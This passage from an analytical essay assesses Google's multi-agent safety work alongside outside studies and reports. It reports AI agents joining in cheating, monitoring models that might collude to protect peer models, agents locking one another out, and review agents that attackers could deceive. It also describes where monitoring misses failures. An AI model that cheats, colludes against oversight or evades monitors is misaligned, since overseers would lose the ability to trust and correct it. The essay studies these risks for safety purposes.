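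It is much less certain that the research changed how Google runs its agents. The fund cannot have contributed findings, since it had opened a week earlier and had no recipients. Much of the best evidence also came later. Anthropic published its experiments in August, and Google DeepMind published its first study of 100 agents in September. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages for more than five weeks when the security documents appeared, but the alert that exposed this came a month later.

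The fund and the internal plan also deal with different situations. The fund excludes solutions that need one party to govern every agent, but Google does govern every agent inside its own business. A reputation system for strangers would add little there, because Google can inspect its agents directly. The power to stop every agent is valuable inside Google but doesn't exist on the open internet.

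### Findings that could carry over

The findings most likely to be useful inside Google come from experiments in which one organisation owned all the agents. Google DeepMind's study is the closest match, since its 100 agents ran on a Google model and shared a library. It suggests that a company should check work before other agents can copy it, and be careful with scoring rules that reward only the first agent to finish. Anthropic's sabotage experiment suggests telling agents when others are working on the same files. A company that controls every agent can easily take these precautions.

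Security may also depend on how a company divides work among its agents. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) examines agents' roles, lines of communication and memory. One concern it raises is that dividing the work can also divide responsibility for safety. If one agent reviews a plan and another carries it out, the review may become only advisory. A company could require the reviewer's approval before anything runs, but that would make the reviewer a single point of failure, and an attacker who deceived it could get anything approved.

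When a company uses AI to check its own AI, the models may collude. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warns in Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) that oversight breaks down if a monitoring model "won't flag failures because it's protecting its peer". In the study of 100 agents, most of those that knew about the cheating opposed it, so copies of one model do not always protect one another. But more than a third joined in, too many for a company to rely on one AI checker for anything important.

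Other findings have little use inside a company. The price gap between strong and weak bargaining agents in Project Deal arose because buyers and sellers wanted different things. Price collusion requires sellers with different owners, and fake identities are a much smaller problem where one company issues all the identities. A plan for internal agents therefore does little about these risks, which are among the hardest at the population level.

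All of these suggestions are inferences from the experiments. Shah and Flynn's announcement does not present any of them as a Google policy.

### What a million coding tasks can't show

Shah and Flynn report that a prototype system for monitoring Google's internal agents has analysed a million coding tasks and passed suspicious cases to people for review. Most of the flagged events showed no hostile intent, and many came from agents that had misread an instruction or were too eager to reach a user's goal. Google used the results to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent. The monitor can respond to problems such as accidental data deletion.

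This finding is mildly reassuring about individual agents, but it can't be used to calculate a rate of misbehaviour. The announcement doesn't give the number of flagged events or the size of the majority, and the finding excludes any events the system missed. If the system had flagged 1,000 events and 90 per cent were innocent mistakes, 100 would still need another explanation.

The finding provides very little evidence about groups, because a population-level failure can happen without a hostile agent. The two pricing agents described earlier did only what their owners had asked. Misreading and overeagerness may also become more dangerous when agents interact. In Anthropic's sabotage experiment, agents misread accidental interference as deliberate obstruction and began to lock one another out. A system that reviewed each agent separately might record three misunderstandings without detecting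 the conflict between them.

Some faults don't show up in any single agent's record. Suppose one agent renames a function in a shared program while another writes new code that uses the old name. Both have done competent work, but the program fails when someone combines their changes. A reviewer would have to compare the two records to find the cause.

Google may already have the data for a better test. It could find tasks in which several agents changed the same files within an hour and compare their failure rate with that of similar tasks done by one agent. This would cover only one company and one type of work, but it would show whether interaction adds to the failures. A million tasks should provide enough cases to detect even a modest effect.

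### How two outside reports treat the same risks

The Frontier Model Forum's brief appeared on 3 June, two weeks before Google's documents. It mostly covers securing one agent through its model, the surrounding software and its tools. But it also says that hostile content can spread between agents and remain in their memories, and that people can't review every output when many agents work in parallel. It adds that common identity-checking systems assume a single principal, whether a person or a machine.

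The brief ends with seven areas for further research, including permissions, monitoring, identity and human oversight. None of them is about cascades or collusion among agents with different owners. The brief is therefore close to Google's layer for individual agents, and Google's paper goes further by treating groups separately. The similarity is weak evidence of independent agreement, because Google belongs to the forum.

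An Australian report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), deals with population risks more directly. It classifies deployments by how much governance the agents share. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources paid the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, to write the report, which was published on 10 August. It neither recommends policy nor commits the government to any.

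Reid and colleagues describe three tiers. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as when an insurer runs its own claims-processing system. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared marketplace and accept its rules. In open environments, agents meet through public infrastructure with no central authority. For each risk, the report identifies who could act and describes the gap if nobody can. About two thirds of its analysis of the tiers covers agents that belong to different owners.

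This classification is more useful than Google's for deciding who should do what. The phrase "multi-agent system" covers both a company's own team of agents, which it can switch off, and a large group of agents with different owners, which nobody can switch off. Google could face all three situations. It has full control over its internal agents. If it ran an advertising market where other businesses' agents bought space, it could set conditions for entry, keep records of the deals and suspend an agent, but it couldn't read the owner's instructions to that agent. If a customer's Google agent dealt with an unknown agent elsewhere on the internet, Google could restrict only its own side of the conversation.

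Google may be able to do the most about population-level risk in the middle case. As the owner of a marketplace, it could test circuit breakers, deposits and limits on repeated requests without waiting for a law. It would also need outside checks if its own agents traded there.

The Australian report doesn't settle how serious the risks are either. Reid and colleagues point to gaps in the evidence about how groups of agents fail, and warn that some oversight methods depend on features of current models that may not last. But they identify who can act on each risk, and which risks no existing body can act on, more specifically than Google does in its public statements to governments.

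### What Google has published since June

Google has since published more research on the problem. On 5 October, Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security* introduced a workshop report on research directions for agents that people can trust. The report builds on contextual integrity, the theory that the norms of a situation determine whether it is right to share information. For example, a shopping agent may give a customer's address to the courier but not to a rival shop. The theory could help to decide what agents may tell one another, but the report sets out research directions and doesn't commit Google's product teams to anything.

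Google DeepMind's December study of agents that police themselves went further by testing a remedy, though that remedy would suit a marketplace run by Google better than the open internet.

A commitment on multi-agent risk would be easy to check if it specified an action and a date. Google could promise to test each new agent among other companies' agents before release and publish the results. It could report how many transactions its agents complete with other owners' agents, or name the person who can order a halt on each of its platforms. Google could take any of these steps without governing anyone else's agents.
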